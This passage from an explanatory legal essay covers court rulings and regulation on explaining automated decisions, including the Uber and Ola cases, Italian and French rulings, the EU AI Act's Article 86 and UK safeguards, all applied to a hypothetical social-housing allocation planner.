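Courts have also dealt with systems that divide work among many people. These systems are closer to the housing planner than credit scoring is, which assesses one person at a time. Uber's matching software gathers nearby drivers and ride requests over a short period and chooses the best set of pairs. The closest driver can lose a ride because a different pairing works better overall, just as A might have to take the second flat so that B can live near the hospital.

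Drivers from Britain and elsewhere sued Uber in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters. In 2021, a lower court held that Uber's matching of drivers with passengers had no significant effect on the drivers. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, because how Uber allocates rides and sets fares affects what drivers earn, and it ordered Uber to explain both. In a parallel case, it ordered Ola, a rival company, to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and fraud scores.

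According to Górski, the court held that Uber had to disclose only how much weight the factors carried across all cases, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court had taken a similar view. A driver might learn that distance usually mattered more than ratings, but not why a particular ride went to someone else. The later Dun & Bradstreet judgment also requires an explanation of the individual result, so a court might ask for more today.

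In another judgment on the same day, the Court of Appeal considered drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the judges found that in most of them the review was little more than symbolic. The drivers won the right to an explanation, but later that year a lower court found that Uber had not properly complied and owed €584,000 in penalties.

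Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, imposed a broader duty on the government in April 2019. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry had used software to assign teachers to posts across the country. Some ended up far from home, while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted. The court ruled that the software was in effect an administrative rule, and that people had to be able to know who had written it and how, what data it used, what priorities it applied, and how it reached decisions. Officials also had to translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges could read it.

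The Council of State held that being unable to understand how the ministry had assigned the posts was enough to invalidate the procedure. In rulings that December, it added that suppliers couldn't use confidentiality to prevent this scrutiny and that a person had to be able to check and overrule the software's decisions. Of these cases, the Italian ones come closest to treating intelligibility as a condition of lawful government.

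But people had written the rules of the Italian software, so the ministry could in principle have explained every placement. The court did not have to decide what happens when a system has learned its rules from data and nobody can explain them.

In 2017, a regional court in Rome ordered the education ministry to give a teachers' union the source code of the software used for teacher transfers. Most teachers couldn't have read the code, and the CJEU would not regard it as an adequate explanation for an individual. But a union can hire programmers to look for errors that affect many of its members at once. A housing office could provide both source code for this kind of review and explanations for individuals.

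### Systems that change their own rules

France's Constitutional Council addressed learned systems more directly in June 2018, when it reviewed a new data protection law. It held that an agency must understand its algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to a person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm was applied to them. An agency therefore can't base an administrative decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. It also can't rely solely on an algorithm whose principles it has to keep secret.

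Suppose the housing office trains a planner on last year's records, tests it, and approves a version that stays fixed until the next review. The ban doesn't seem to cover this planner, because it doesn't revise its own rules. A planner that adjusted itself after every allocation could not lawfully be the sole basis for decisions unless officials approved the changes. Even the fixed version would have to meet the separate duty to explain, which could be very difficult if it were a large neural network.

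The French council was reviewing a statute, not an individual's complaint, so nobody received an explanation as a result. Its rule also applies only when the algorithm is the sole basis for a decision, so an office could keep a self-revising planner if an official genuinely made the final choice.

The CJEU took a similar position in 2022, in a case about screening air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. The EU directive required authorities to compare passengers with criteria set in advance. The judges held that this ruled out self-learning systems that could change the criteria or their weights without human review. As Górski notes, they also recognised that opaque reasoning can deprive people of an effective remedy in court. That concern could apply to a housing planner, but the ban depended on the directive's wording.

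### The fine on Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed the largest penalty in this area, fining Uber €824,990,000 for a different kind of failure, unlawful automated decision-making. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that Uber automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, it closed the accounts permanently. Drivers couldn't earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

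The investigation began when a human rights organisation submitted complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. It found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and had not told drivers enough about them. According to the EDPB, Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine, and no court has yet given a final decision.

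Neither finding depended on whether anyone could interpret Uber's software. A rule that closes an account when its average rating falls below a fixed number is easy to understand, but applying it automatically, without proper notice or human review, could still break the law. Conversely, an opaque model might be lawful if one of the exceptions applied and the company met its duties to explain the decision and let people contest it.

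The fine may persuade other companies to add human review, but the money doesn't go to the drivers. Anyone who lost income would have to claim compensation separately.

### When an official makes the final decision

These cases give organisations a reason to have a person approve whatever the software recommends. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act addresses part of this problem, because it covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems even if a person makes them. People can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

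The list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, so a planner that allocated social housing would probably count. C could ask how much the official had relied on the planner and why C's application had failed. But the article doesn't require anyone to be able to interpret the planner's calculations. It also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that it doesn't cover credit scoring, because the EU's consumer credit directive has its own right to an explanation.

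Article 86 was originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act that year, after the European Commission proposed delaying rules on high-risk systems, so anyone relying on the article would need to check the amended timetable.

British law distinguishes more sharply between automated and assisted decisions. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains that new safeguards for significant, solely automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. People have a right to information about the decision, and they can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even if the software strongly influenced the outcome.

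Huq argues that an older duty, which requires officials to take reasonable steps to get the information they need for a decision, can fill some of this gap. In the 1970s, a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, decided to keep its selective grammar schools. The education secretary ordered it to abandon them, partly because teachers were threatening not to help select pupils. The courts found his order unlawful because he had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the council could manage the selection without the teachers.

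By the same reasoning, Huq argues, officials who rely heavily on an AI recommendation should check whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as inquire into the facts of the case. If a housing officer signs C's refusal after an audit has suggested that the model underrates people under 25, the officer might have to find out how serious the problem is and whether it affects C. An office could meet this duty with good test results, even if it couldn't interpret the model.

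The duty protects C less than it may seem to, because a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. C can't win just by showing that further tests would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review when important rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because the more officials rely on a system, the more central information about it becomes to a rational decision. On that view, C would still have to persuade a judge that the missing information was central enough to the decision.

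The table compares the main routes open to someone in C's position.

| Law | Decisions it covers | What C could obtain |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | An explanation of how the office actually used C's data to reach the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of a listed high-risk system, including decisions a person makes | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
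| UK safeguards since February 2026 | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
| UK duty to inquire | Decisions by public authorities, including those AI assists | A court's review of whether officials knew enough to decide |

Officials can move a decision from one row to another by adding a human reviewer, and they have a legal incentive to do so. But a reviewer who approves every recommendation within seconds isn't meaningfully involved. The Amsterdam judges reached much the same conclusion about Uber's staff.

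### Justifying a decision instead of explaining a model

Górski thinks lawyers have concentrated on the wrong kind of explanation. He distinguishes how someone reached a decision (the context of discovery) from what justifies it (the context of justification). A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law, and an argument that connects them to the verdict.

Górski argues that organisations using software should give reasons for their decisions, as judges do. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't write only that the expert decided the case, and a bank that buys a credit score shouldn't be able to say only that the score was low. It should explain which facts mattered, why they were relevant, and how the law and its own terms led to the refusal. Górski calls a list of model weights a "regulatory fiction" because the bank appears to comply with the law by disclosing it, but the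 customer can't act on it.

His evidence comes partly from studies in which he and his colleagues showed technical explanations to lawyers. The lawyers, who were used to facts and arguments, struggled to understand passages in which the software had highlighted the words that most influenced its answer. This is a good reason not to send such material to the public, but it is weaker evidence about other formats. A loan applicant might find a sentence such as "you would have been accepted with €500 less debt" clear.

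The main objection is that a good justification may have little to do with what the software did. C could learn from a truthful letter that the law allows ranking by predicted gain and that 0.38 was too low, but not that the model had lowered C's figure because of C's postcode.

CK's case shows that this danger is real. The agency told her she had a very good score, which did not explain the refusal. The CJEU required explanations to describe the principles actually applied. This made accuracy part of the legal standard, so a persuasive explanation would not be enough on its own.

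Some of this is compatible with Górski's view. He accepts that technical methods can reveal that a model discriminates by age, for example, and that people can use such findings in court. He objects to giving customers the raw output and leaving them to interpret it. He also draws on EU guidelines under which organisations should say why each category of data is relevant. An office that had to explain why postcodes were relevant would have to mention them, provided that it knew the model relied on them. Somebody would have to examine the model to find that out.

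A justification for C should therefore start with what the planner did. Staff could use technical tests to find which facts affected C's predicted gain, then decide whether the law allows the office to rely on them. The office could explain the result in ordinary language in the letter and keep the calculations for a regulator. If it couldn't find a lawful reason that matched the evidence, it should reconsider the refusal rather than reword the letter.

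Górski suggests that language models could eventually write these justifications, with logical rules to limit invented claims. This would make individual letters easy to write, but it would also make any decision easy to defend convincingly. An office could test for this by giving the system a sample of cases with the outcomes reversed. If it produced equally convincing arguments for giving C the flat and for refusing it, its letters would be poor evidence that the office had decided correctly.
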